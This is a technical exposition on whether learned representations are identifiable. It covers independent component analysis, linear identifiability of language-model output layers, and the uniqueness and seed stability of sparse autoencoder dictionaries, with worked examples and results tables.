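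They also give a short proof for smooth densities. With two sources, independence means that the logarithm of the joint density is a function of s₁ plus a function of s₂. Its matrix of second derivatives is therefore diagonal, with entries d₁(s₁) and d₂(s₂). Rotating the axes by an angle θ creates an off-diagonal entry of size (d₁ − d₂) sin θ cos θ. If the rotated coordinates are also independent, this entry must be zero at every point. So either θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the sources or reverses their signs, or d₁ equals d₂ everywhere. Since d₁ depends only on s₁ and d₂ only on s₂, they can be equal everywhere only if both are constant, which makes both sources Gaussian.

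The directions of non-Gaussian sources can be identified even when a few other sources are Gaussian. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves a theorem from the 1970s that covers any number of sources, even more sources than measurements. If no two sources share a direction, then every non-Gaussian source has the same direction in all models that fit the data, and only the directions of Gaussian sources can vary.

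### Two uniform sources

Suppose two independent sources are each uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, which gives them variance 1. The points (s₁, s₂) fill a square evenly. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus the Gaussian value of 3, is −1.2 for a uniform variable. For a mixture w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ with w₁² + w₂² = 1, it is

w₁⁴k₁ + w₂⁴k₂,

where k₁ and k₂ are the excess kurtoses of the sources. An axis that lies along a source gives −1.2. An axis turned by 15 degrees gives −1.05, one turned by 30 degrees gives −0.75, and one turned by 45 degrees, where both weights are 0.71, gives −0.6. We can therefore find the sources by turning an axis until the excess kurtosis is as far from zero as possible. Forré proves that this always leads to a source, unless every source has an excess kurtosis of zero.

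The coordinates at 45 degrees are uncorrelated but not independent. The first coordinate reaches its maximum of 2.45 only when both sources are at their maximum, which makes the second coordinate 0.

A non-Gaussian source can have an excess kurtosis of zero. One example is a variable that is 0 two-thirds of the time and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability. If both sources follow this distribution, excess kurtosis is zero at every angle and cannot be used to find the axes. The model is still identifiable by Comon's theorem, and another measure of non-Gaussianity can find the axes.

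### Independence fixes nothing once mixing can be curved

Concepts do not combine linearly to produce text or images. Nonlinear ICA therefore replaces the matrix with an unknown smooth, invertible function:

x = f(s).

With this change, independence no longer determines the sources. If we rotate the two uniform sources by 45 degrees, the points fill a diamond. Call the rotated coordinates x₁ and x₂. For a given x₁, x₂ is uniform between −(2.45 − |x₁|) and 2.45 − |x₁|. Dividing x₂ by 2.45 − |x₁| gives a variable that is uniform between −1 and 1 for every x₁, and therefore independent of x₁. Linear ICA rules out the 45-degree axes because x₁ and x₂ are dependent, but nonlinear ICA allows this division, which removes the dependence, so it can return x₁ as a source.

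Darmois had found the general recipe by 1952. Keep x₁, and replace x₂ with its rank among the values that occur together with that x₁:

y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

This rank is uniform between 0 and 1 for every x₁, so it is independent of x₁. Starting with x₂ instead gives a different solution, as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes. We could also use almost any smooth function of both measurements as the first source. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalized the construction in 1999.

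Knowing the distributions of the sources does not make a nonlinear mixture identifiable. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) uses a spiral that rotates each point by 180 degrees times its distance from the centre. The point (0.5, 0) moves to (0, 0.5), and (1, 0) moves to (−1, 0). Two independent Gaussian sources remain independent and Gaussian after this rotation, although each new coordinate depends on both sources. The same construction works for other distributions if we stretch each source into a Gaussian, apply the spiral and reverse the stretching.

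In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues used a variation of Darmois's argument in research on disentanglement, the search for representations in which each coordinate follows one underlying factor. Many disentanglement models start from independent Gaussian latent variables (unobserved variables assumed to have produced the data). Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that this adds the rotation problem from the linear case to the nonlinear problem. Such a model can reproduce the data perfectly even though its coordinates mix the factors.

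### Using a second observed variable

The sources become identifiable if we also observe a variable *u* that changes their distributions. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) gives a time stamp, a class label and an environment index as examples. The sources must be independent for each value of *u*, and *f* must not depend on *u*.

Suppose two Gaussian sources both have variance 1 in the first hour of a recording, and the variance of s₁ rises to 4 in the second hour. The density of x in either hour is the density of the sources multiplied by a factor that depends only on f. Dividing one density by the other cancels that factor, which leaves

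log p₂(x) − log p₁(x) = 0.375s₁² − 0.69.

We can estimate the left side from the data without knowing f, which gives us the square of s₁ but not its sign. In general, several variances change at once, so each comparison gives a weighted sum of squares. With enough hours in which the variances change in different ways, these sums determine the squares up to a linear map. Linear ICA can then separate the squares, provided the sources are also independent over the whole recording. In 2020, Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues removed this last condition and extended the result to a broad family of distributions.

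Hyvärinen, Hiroaki Sasaki and Richard Turner proposed a way to recover the sources with a neural network in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018). They train a classifier to distinguish true pairs of an observation x and an auxiliary variable *u* from pairs in which they have shuffled the values of *u*. The classifier can succeed only by learning how the distribution of x depends on *u*, and under the theory's conditions its hidden features recover the sources. A researcher who can intervene on the latent variables can also deliberately produce the changes in their distribution that the theory requires.

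### What ordinary training fixes

Developers do not train language models to find independent sources. They train them to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The last layer turns a text x into an activation f(x), and the model assigns each possible token *y* a probability proportional to

exp(f(x)·g(y)),

where g(y) is a learned vector for that token. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that these probabilities determine f up to an invertible linear map. For any two tokens *a* and *b*,

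log p(a|x) − log p(b|x) = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).

If the activation has *M* numbers, *M* such equations determine it, as long as the *M* difference vectors are linearly independent. This requires more tokens than dimensions. If two models give identical probabilities, the left sides of their equations are identical, so the activation of one model is a linear function of the activation of the other.

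The token vectors change correspondingly, so every dot product stays the same. A claim about the difference vector that favours "yes" over "no" therefore holds for every model with the same probabilities. A claim about the fifth neuron, or a claim that the directions of two concepts are perpendicular, may hold for only some of them.

Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers of the four models were closer to linear functions of one another than three earlier layers were. The theorem covers only the layer just before the output. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends it to earlier layers, but the match there is only approximate, and how close it is depends on how much the rest of the network stretches or compresses distances.

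*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes two restrictions, so the models can have different widths and their vectors don't have to span the whole space. The linear map then relates only the parts of the activations that affect the probabilities. The other parts can differ in any way, so a direction found there may be absent from another model that makes the same predictions.

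Marconato and colleagues then asked which linear patterns all such models must share. One example involves a linear probe for the question "Is the text written in English?". Suppose a linear function of a model's activation for a text gives the activation it would have after reading the text and the question, at least in the part that matters for the answer. If one model has this property within the parts of its activations that affect the probabilities, all models with the same probabilities have it, and a linear probe for the answer works in all of them.

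The guarantee is weaker for parallel vectors. If the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest" in one model, the same must hold in every equivalent model, but only within the part of the space that affects the probabilities. Researchers often see such parallels in the full space, which Marconato and colleagues take as a sign that the architecture or training procedure favours some equivalent models over others.

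### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

Two trained models never output exactly the same probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can output almost the same probabilities even though their representations are far from linearly related.

A small case of their construction has four classes and two dimensions. The first model places the activations for the classes at north, east, south and west, and gives each class a label vector in the same direction. The second model swaps the east and south classes, along with their label vectors. No linear map takes the first arrangement to the second, because it would keep the north and south classes opposite each other, and in the second model they are at right angles. But if the label vectors have length 10, both models give the correct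 label a probability of 0.9999. The models differ only in how they divide the remaining probability among the wrong labels, and this difference shrinks towards zero as the label vectors grow.

Nielsen and colleagues also found that some image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, performed about equally well but had clearly different representations. In experiments with synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations. They also define a stricter distance between models, based on how much the logarithms of the probabilities vary, and prove that models close by this measure have similar representations. Matching accuracy or loss between two models is therefore weak evidence that a location found in one exists in the other.

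### Capacity and single neurons

Roeder and colleagues compare trained models with one another. Zhou and Klindt (*Complete or Sparse*, 2026) ask when a trained network recovers the latent variables themselves. They assume that an invertible function maps the latents z to the input and that the labels have probabilities softmax(Wz), so the log-ratio of any two labels' probabilities is linear in z. They also assume that the network has *m* activations followed by a linear readout, and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. The rank of W, n′, is the number of independent combinations of latents that affect the labels.

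If *m* is at least n′, every optimal network has activations of the form

h(z) = Az + ν(z),

where the readout ignores ν(z). The part of the activation that affects the labels is thus linear in the latents. Much of this conclusion comes from the assumption about the labels. If the log-ratios depended linearly on the square of a non-negative latent, the network would recover the square.

If *m* is smaller than n′, the optimum is nonlinear except in special cases. A linear encoder with too few activations has to map some latent directions to zero, although the correct probabilities change along them. A nonlinear encoder can recover part of the loss. Zhou and Klindt tested this with n′ = 8, 64 classes and between 2 and 10 activations. With fewer than 8 activations, a nonlinear encoder predicted the labels better than a linear one for all three latent distributions they tried. With 8 or more,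 both were almost perfect.

It is not known which case applies to language models. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 activations at its last layer and about 50,000 tokens to predict, so n′ could be far larger than *m*. Having more concepts than neurons does no harm as long as the predictions depend on at most *m* combinations of the concepts.

Zhou and Klindt need many more assumptions to show that a single neuron corresponds to a single latent. The numbers of neurons, latents and relevant combinations must all be equal. Within each class, the latents must be independent and follow exponential distributions, with the same total entropy (a measure of spread) in every class. Activations cannot be negative. Among the networks with the lowest loss and a fixed variance within classes, training must select the one with the smallest average squared activation.

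A small calculation shows how these conditions work together. In a class where two latents both have mean 1 and variance 1, two neurons that each copy one latent have a total average squared activation of 4. Neurons that compute 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂ and 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ have the same total variance, but their total average squared activation is 5.92 because mixing raises their means. With negative weights, 0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂ and 0.8z₂ − 0.6z₁, it would be only 2.08, so the result depends on ruling out negative activations.

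The experiments used five latents and 100 classes. Zhou and Klindt measured linear alignment by how well a linear function of the activations predicts the latents, and axis alignment by the average correlation between each latent and its matching neuron. The first row below is the reference setting, which includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Each of the other rows changes one condition.

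| Setting | Linear alignment | Axis alignment |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions met, weight decay 0.03 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| No weight decay | 0.999 | 0.829 |
| Unequal entropy across classes | 0.960 | 0.662 |
| Latents correlated at 0.5 within classes | 0.971 | 0.968 |

Linear alignment stayed high throughout, but axis alignment varied with the model, the data and the training. All ten runs with weight decay reached an axis alignment of 0.90 within a million steps, compared with only three of ten without it. Adding a constant term for each class to the readout undid most of the damage from unequal entropy. Reversing the sign of each latent with probability 0.1 reduced axis alignment to 0.770, and with probability 0.5 to 0.049. Allowing negative activations made less difference than one might expect from the theory, since an encoder with unrestricted outputs still reached 0.968 with weight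 decay.

Sparsity can also make individual latents recoverable. If only a few latents are active at a time and a spark condition keeps different sparse combinations distinguishable, the activations determine every latent, even when there are more latents than neurons. Zhou and Klindt stored 16 latents in 8 activations and tried to recover them with dictionary learning, without access to the true values. The average correlation between the recovered and true values was about 0.86 with one active latent at a time, and lower with two or three.

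Real networks offer only indirect evidence, because nobody knows their true latents. Zhou and Klindt predicted that neurons with more selective responses would be more likely to have a close match in another network. The prediction held for all twelve comparisons among four image models and, more weakly, for three small language models. The correlations for neurons recorded from two macaques (0.158 and 0.135) were not statistically significant. The pattern fits the theory, but it would also appear if selective neurons matched for some other reason, such as a shared response to common visual patterns.

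### Are a language model's concepts independent?

Concepts such as France and Paris tend to occur together, so they can be far from independent. Suppose France appears in 2% of passages and Paris in 1%, and half of the passages about Paris also mention France. Both then appear in 0.5% of passages, 25 times as often as if they were independent. Skills are also used together. For example, a word problem requires both reading and arithmetic.

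Linear ICA cannot return both concepts when they are correlated, because whitening forces its outputs to be uncorrelated. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of France and Paris, each with variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.5. If the first output is exactly s₁, the second must be proportional to s₂ − 0.5s₁, the part of Paris that France does not predict. Deleting the first component then also removes 0.5s₁ from the Paris direction, and deleting the second leaves 0.5s₁ in that direction. Neither deletion removes exactly one concept, even though both components may be perfectly reproducible.

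With linear mixing, researchers can check for this problem. If the sources are dependent, usually no rotation makes the outputs fully independent, and the remaining dependence shows up in the data. This check is useless with nonlinear mixing, because Darmois's construction produces independent outputs whatever the true sources are.

Methods that use an auxiliary variable *u* require the sources to be independent only within each value of *u*. If *u* is the topic of a document, the concepts France and Paris would have to be independent among travel articles and among sports reports. This is more plausible than independence across all text, but still doubtful. Khemakhem and colleagues showed in 2020 that the sources need not be independent even within each value of *u*, provided that their dependence is the same for every value. Concepts would probably violate this condition too, since Paris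 is likely to occur with Milan in fashion articles and with Versailles in history articles.

The experiment with correlated latents is more encouraging, because a correlation of 0.5 within classes barely reduced axis alignment. But it used five simulated latents that met all the other assumptions, and a language model may have many thousands of concepts that depend on each other more strongly and in more varied ways.

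Linear identifiability does not require independence. The theorems about next-token predictors use only the form of the output layer and the variety of tokens, and Zhou and Klindt's linear result allows any dependence among latents, provided they still vary in every direction. If concepts are dependent, claims about the subspace that drives a model's predictions can still hold, but claims about individual axes need another assumption, such as sparsity.

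## Sparse autoencoders and the uniqueness of sparse dictionaries

Researchers who want to identify individual directions in a language model most often assume sparsity. If a text involves only a few of the many concepts a model has learned, its activation should be a sum of a few directions from a long list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to learn this list. Its encoder turns an activation x of *n* numbers into a code z, a list of *K* numbers that are nearly all zero. Its decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation:

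z = σ(Ex + b), x̂ = Dz + c.

E and D are matrices, b and c are lists of constants, and σ is a function that sets most entries of the code to zero. Each column of D is a vector of length 1 in activation space, called an atom or a feature, and the atoms together form the dictionary. *K* is usually much larger than *n*. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to bring x̂ close to x, typically on hundreds of millions of activations. In a TopK SAE, σ keeps only the *k* largest entries of the code. Older designs use a ReLU and add to the loss an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the code's entries.

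A researcher who reports that a concept is feature 4,217 claims both that column 4,217 of D is the concept's direction and that entry 4,217 of the code is active when the concept is present. A second training run could produce results that contradict either claim.

### Unique codes for a known dictionary

Suppose first that we already know D and only need the code. Take three atoms in the plane:

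d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8).

The activation (1.6, 0.8) equals both d₁ + d₃ and 1.6d₁ + 0.8d₂. Both codes reconstruct the activation exactly, with two active entries and no negative ones. If the SAE returns d₁ + d₃, ablating feature 3 leaves (1, 0). If it returns 1.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, feature 3 is inactive and ablating it changes nothing. The objective of a TopK SAE with *k* = 2 has the same value for both codes. An L1 penalty favours d₁ + d₃, whose entries sum to 2 rather than 2.4, but this preference comes from the penalty, not the data.

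In 2003, David Donoho and Michael Elad published a general condition for uniqueness based on the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. If the spark exceeds 2*k*, no activation has two different codes with *k* or fewer active entries. If two such codes did give the same activation, so that Dz = Dz′, then D(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2*k* nonzero entries, 2*k* or fewer atoms would be dependent, contradicting the condition on the spark. In the example, any two atoms are independent but all three together are dependent, so the spark is 3. This guarantees unique codes for *k* = 1 but not for *k* = 2.

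An SAE's codes can be unique even when the spark of its dictionary is too small to guarantee it, because the spark condition allows negative entries and most SAEs do not. For example, three atoms 120 degrees apart in a plane have a spark of only 3, but every point in the plane can be written in only one way as a non-negative combination of at most two of them.

Computing the spark of a large dictionary is NP-hard, as Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, point out, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently. A cheaper test uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute dot product between two different atoms. If *s* atoms are dependent, the one with the largest coefficient is a combination of the other *s* − 1 with coefficients no larger than 1. Its dot product with itself is 1, but its dot product with that combination is at most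 (*s* − 1)μ. So *s* is at least 1 + 1/μ, and codes are unique whenever

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

In the example μ is 0.8 and the right-hand side is 1.125, so the guarantee again covers only one active entry.

A large dictionary cannot have a very small coherence. The Welch bound states that for *K* atoms in *n* dimensions, μ is at least

√((K − n) / (n(K − 1))).

For 131,072 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the size of a large SAE on Llama 3 8B, μ is at least about 0.0154. The coherence guarantee therefore covers at most 33 active entries, even if the atoms are spread out as evenly as possible. For 16,384 atoms in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2, it covers at most 14 active entries, but researchers have trained SAEs of this size with 64 active entries.

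Trained dictionaries can be much further from meeting the guarantee's conditions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) note in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms, because a non-negative code needs separate atoms for the two ends of an axis. One such pair raises μ almost to 1.

But the coherence bound is sufficient for uniqueness, not necessary. If we drew 131,072 directions at random in 4,096 dimensions, any 4,096 of them would be linearly independent with probability 1. The spark would then be 4,097, and codes with up to 2,048 active entries would be unique. So having more than 33 active entries is not evidence that a code is ambiguous.

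Unique codes can still be unstable if some atoms are nearly dependent. The restricted isometry property rules this out by requiring that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some δ below 1 and every z with at most 2*k* nonzero entries. If two codes with *k* active entries both reconstruct an activation to within ε, their reconstructions differ by at most 2ε, so the codes differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). With δ = 0.75, this is 4ε. Checking the property directly would mean testing every set of 2*k* atoms, which is impossible for a dictionary with thousands of them.

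### Learning the dictionary as well

An SAE has to learn its atoms and its codes together. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, studied when the data determine both. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt their theorem to SAEs. For any *K* and *k*, there is a set of

k · (K choose k)²

sparse codes that is rich enough to determine the dictionary, where (K choose k) is the number of ways to pick *k* atoms. If two dictionaries both meet the spark condition and both reproduce the resulting activations exactly with *k* active entries, they are the same up to reordering and rescaling.

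The formula gives 940,800 codes for 16 atoms and *k* = 3. For 4,096 atoms and *k* = 40 it gives more than 10¹⁹⁴, so no training set could meet this requirement. In practice, far fewer examples can be enough. Song and colleagues generated 50,000 activations from 16 random atoms in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. The atoms learned by a TopK SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for an SAE with an L1 penalty.

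Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards the conditions of the theorem. The code is sparse by construction, exact reconstruction minimises the loss, and the dictionary satisfies the spark condition if the encoder correctly recovers every sparse code from its reconstruction. On real activations, however, reconstruction is not exact. A TopK SAE with 16,384 atoms and *k* = 64 leaves about 11% of the variance in GPT-2's activations unexplained.

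The theorem also assumes that the dictionary has the right number of atoms, and nobody knows that number for a language model. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 atoms for 80 true features, the learned atoms matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Runs can fill the spare atoms in different ways, so they can disagree even though each has found the true features. With 80 atoms for 800 features, similarity to the true features fell to 0.75 and similarity between runs fell to 0.60.

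### Recovery under extreme sparsity

Some theorems guarantee recovery of the true features under stronger assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an SAE whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. It assumes that features occur independently and with equal probability, and that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. As the probability of each feature approaches zero, the true directions minimize the loss. If the SAE has exactly as many atoms as there are features, this solution is unique up to reordering. Recovery works in this limit because almost every nonzero activation contains a single feature, which a ReLU can separate from the others, as in the earlier example of three features in two neurons.

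Recovery can fail when several features are active together. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, three directions 120 degrees apart have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The directions sum to zero, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation, and no method could tell them apart. Their SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0, so it also loses the second feature.

The assumption about dot products also limits how many features the theorem can cover. At most 2*n* nonzero vectors in *n* dimensions can have pairwise dot products that are all zero or negative. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the limit is 8,192, so the theorem cannot cover a model with 131,072 features in such a layer.

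Training may not find the best dictionary even if it is unique. The loss of an SAE has many local minima, and Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to these. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) therefore study a training procedure that monitors how often each unit of the SAE is active and adjusts the unit's bias to keep that rate near a target. They prove that the procedure recovers every feature if the activations are sparse, non-negative mixtures that satisfy the assumptions of their statistical model. They also tested a practical version on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The features learned by this version recurred across three seeds more often than those of a TopK SAE, but less often than those of an SAE with an L1 penalty in three of four comparisons.

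### How many features recur in a second run

Reruns on real activations have produced very different headline figures.

| Study | Model | Atoms | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Share of features that match in both encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Share of features that match in both encoder and decoder | 42% |
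| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average cosine similarity of matched atoms | 0.80 |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Average chance that an atom reappears in another run | 75% |

All four rows refer to TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose changed only the random initial weights and kept the data and its order the same. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

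Song and colleagues average the similarity of paired atoms without requiring any pair to pass a threshold. If 30% of features match at 0.95 and the other 70% at 0.6, the average is about 0.7, although only 30% of features pass the threshold of 0.7. An average of 0.80 therefore does not mean that 80% of features recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* applies the 0.7 threshold but compares only the decoder vectors, which makes a match easier. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average best similarity, the share of features above 0.7, and the share that also agree in encoder and decoder. Paulo and Belrose's experiments and those on GPT-2 show little difference between pairing features one to one and pairing each with its nearest neighbour.

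Dictionary size also affects how much the features overlap between runs, though not always in the same direction. On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in those with more active entries, and more overlap after longer training. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* calls a feature unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of other runs. When the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 entries, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2. The share also varied widely by layer. In GPT-2 with the smaller dictionary, it was only 3% at layer 10, compared with 22% at layer 4.

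The studies disagree about which type of SAE is most reproducible. On GPT-2, 81% of features in an SAE with an L1 penalty reappeared in at least 95% of runs, compared with 52% for a TopK SAE with about the same number of active entries. However, the L1 SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 more stable, but Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent on Pythia-160M. They tuned each design for the highest consistency, and their L1 dictionary contained more rarely active features, which lowered its average consistency.

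Rare features were generally less consistent across runs. In Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries, features active at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones. An SAE is therefore less reliable for locating rarely used knowledge than for locating a common grammatical pattern.

### Unstable features and the subspaces they span

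The largest rerun study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each on a billion tokens. About half of the features (45% in one comparison and 52% in another) reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 8–10% reappeared in at most 5%. About 8% of features were still unstable after training on ten billion tokens.

Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones, and removing them affected the model's predictions much less, even when the experimenters removed four times as many. Automatic explanations of unstable features often described letter patterns, such as words that begin with "Tro", while those of stable features more often described phrases and grammatical roles.

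The unstable atoms of different runs nevertheless occupied similar subspaces. The main directions of the unstable atoms in one run captured the unstable atoms of another run almost as well as that run's own main directions did. A simulation showed how this can happen, using data generated from 80 features spread over 32 dimensions and 20 more that all lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but an atom in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. Any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark of the whole dictionary is at most 3, and runs can describe the plane with different atoms.

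The simulation does not establish that this is why features are unstable in GPT-2. The subspace in GPT-2 is also much larger than a plane. The unstable atoms have an effective dimension, a measure of how many directions they spread over, of about 450 to 500 out of 768, so knowing that a concept lies in that subspace does little to narrow down its location.

Stability is still a useful check on whether a dictionary reflects anything the model learned. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had very few stable features, although many features still received automatic explanations with high scores. Paulo and Belrose also found convincing explanations for features that did not recur. One feature in their first run responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in the second run responded to word fragments, often in other languages.

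### A stable dictionary can have unstable codes

Most seed studies compare atoms, but two runs can have the same atoms and use them differently. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries allow this no matter how accurate the reconstruction is. Their construction puts four atoms in one plane, for example (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the two axis atoms and also 0.75 times the sum of the two tilted atoms. One encoder can always use the axis atoms and another the tilted atoms, with exactly the same reconstructions. The dictionary in the proof is contrived because all its atoms lie in a subspace of only *k* dimensions, so the theorem does not show that trained dictionaries have this defect.

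To find out when codes are reproducible, Nelson and colleagues relax the restricted isometry property to cover only the sets of atoms that occur in the data, rather than every possible set. For any two inputs, they require the isometry inequality to hold for every combination of the atoms active on either one. With *k* = 40, that is at most 80 atoms. This approximate property can be estimated from samples, and a penalty in the training loss can encourage it.

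They prove that if two SAEs meet this condition and both reconstruct the data well, they have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign. The theorem also requires that no two atoms always occur together, and that for each set of active atoms the strengths vary independently enough to fill a region of *k* dimensions. While formalizing the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, Nelson and colleagues discovered that the original version of this last assumption was too weak, and they corrected it.

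The guarantee applies only to the input distribution the SAE was trained on, and agreement becomes exact only as the reconstruction error approaches zero. The paper's SAEs on Pythia-160M had an average squared error between 0.15 and 0.18 on activations scaled to length 1.

Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to a TopK SAE with 4,096 atoms and *k* = 40. They first allowed negative entries in the code, then added the isometry penalty, and then replaced the encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. The table gives the average similarity of matched atoms across runs and the overlap of the codes, which is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The synthetic data came from random atoms.

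| SAE | Atoms, synthetic | Codes, synthetic | Atoms, Pythia-160M | Codes, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative entries allowed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Isometry penalty added | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On the synthetic data, allowing negative entries made the atoms similar across runs, but the codes still overlapped by less than half. The usual encoder, a single matrix multiplication followed by a cut-off, was too simple to find the right code. When Nelson and colleagues kept the same atoms and replaced this encoder with a slower search algorithm, the overlap rose to 0.914. The five-step encoder also almost eliminated the problem.

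The results on Pythia-160M were less encouraging. Allowing negative entries raised the overlap from 0.398 to 0.631, or from roughly 23 shared atoms out of 40 to 31. The isometry penalty then lowered the overlap, although it raised it from 0.524 to 0.585 on DINOv2, an image model. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction on Pythia-160M but the least reproducible codes. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution for this encoder.

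### Good performance without the same features

A dictionary that reconstructs activations well may thus be hard to reproduce. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* when they varied the amount of training data. They trained four types of SAE on 5, 25 or 50 million activations from three language models and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

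Reconstruction was close to the reference even with 5 million activations, and several other scores changed little, but the features changed much more. In a version of TopK on Gemma-2 2B, only 2.2% of features matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's rule after 5 million activations, and 28.9% after 50 million. Without the similarity threshold, the figures were 66.6% and 83.5%. Most features therefore had an identifiable partner long before the two pointed in nearly the same direction. Scores for removing knowledge by suppressing features varied with the design and did not improve steadily with more data, so successful removal is not evidence that another SAE would contain the same features.

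These figures are not seed-stability rates, because the SAEs in each pair trained on different amounts of data. The runs may also have started from the same random weights, which would make the dictionaries more alike. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same index, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features of the smaller and larger runs converge as both datasets grow, but they assume that training finds an optimal dictionary and that all optimal dictionaries have the same features.

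### What "this concept is feature 4,217" may claim

A feature's index, such as 4,217, has no meaning outside one trained SAE, because the atoms can be reordered without changing anything else. Wang and colleagues designed an ordered SAE that gives a feature's position some meaning by training the first atoms to reconstruct the data without the later ones. On Gemma-2 2B, its feature order agreed better across seeds than that of comparable designs, but the average similarity of its atoms was lower.

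A more modest claim is that entry 4,217 of a named SAE is active on texts about a concept. Researchers can check this on new texts, and it can be true even if no other SAE has such a feature. To claim that the model itself represents the concept along the feature's direction, they also need to find that direction in SAEs trained with other seeds and dictionary sizes. If they claim that the feature explains a particular output, its code on that input must recur in those SAEs too.

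Even perfect agreement between seeds would not show that the model uses the same units as the SAE. Suppose a model represents animals with a direction a and adds a perpendicular direction b when the animal is a dog. With the atoms a and b, encoding a dog takes two active entries that sum to 2. If the SAE replaces b with the atom (a + b)/√2, encoding a dog takes only one entry, of 1.41, and the reconstruction is just as good. Both the L1 penalty and a tight TopK limit favour the replacement, so every run might learn it. The "animal" feature would then be inactive on dogs, and deleting it would not change the model's representation of dogs.

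Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves a general version of this for SAEs with an L1 penalty. In an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when another one is. Dorrell also shows that as a dictionary grows very wide, it splits concepts until every direction in the data has its own atom. How much of "animal" belongs to feature 4,217 therefore depends partly on how many atoms the researcher chose. Before claiming that deleting the feature removes the concept, a researcher has to test the deletion on dogs as well as other animals.

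## Causal representation learning and the use of interventions

Causal representation learning compares several collections of activations between which something has changed, whereas independent component analysis and sparse autoencoders look for structure in one collection. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) describe the field's central problem as discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations, such as the positions of objects from the pixels of an image. These latent variables may cause one another, so the aim is to recover both the variables and their causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects.

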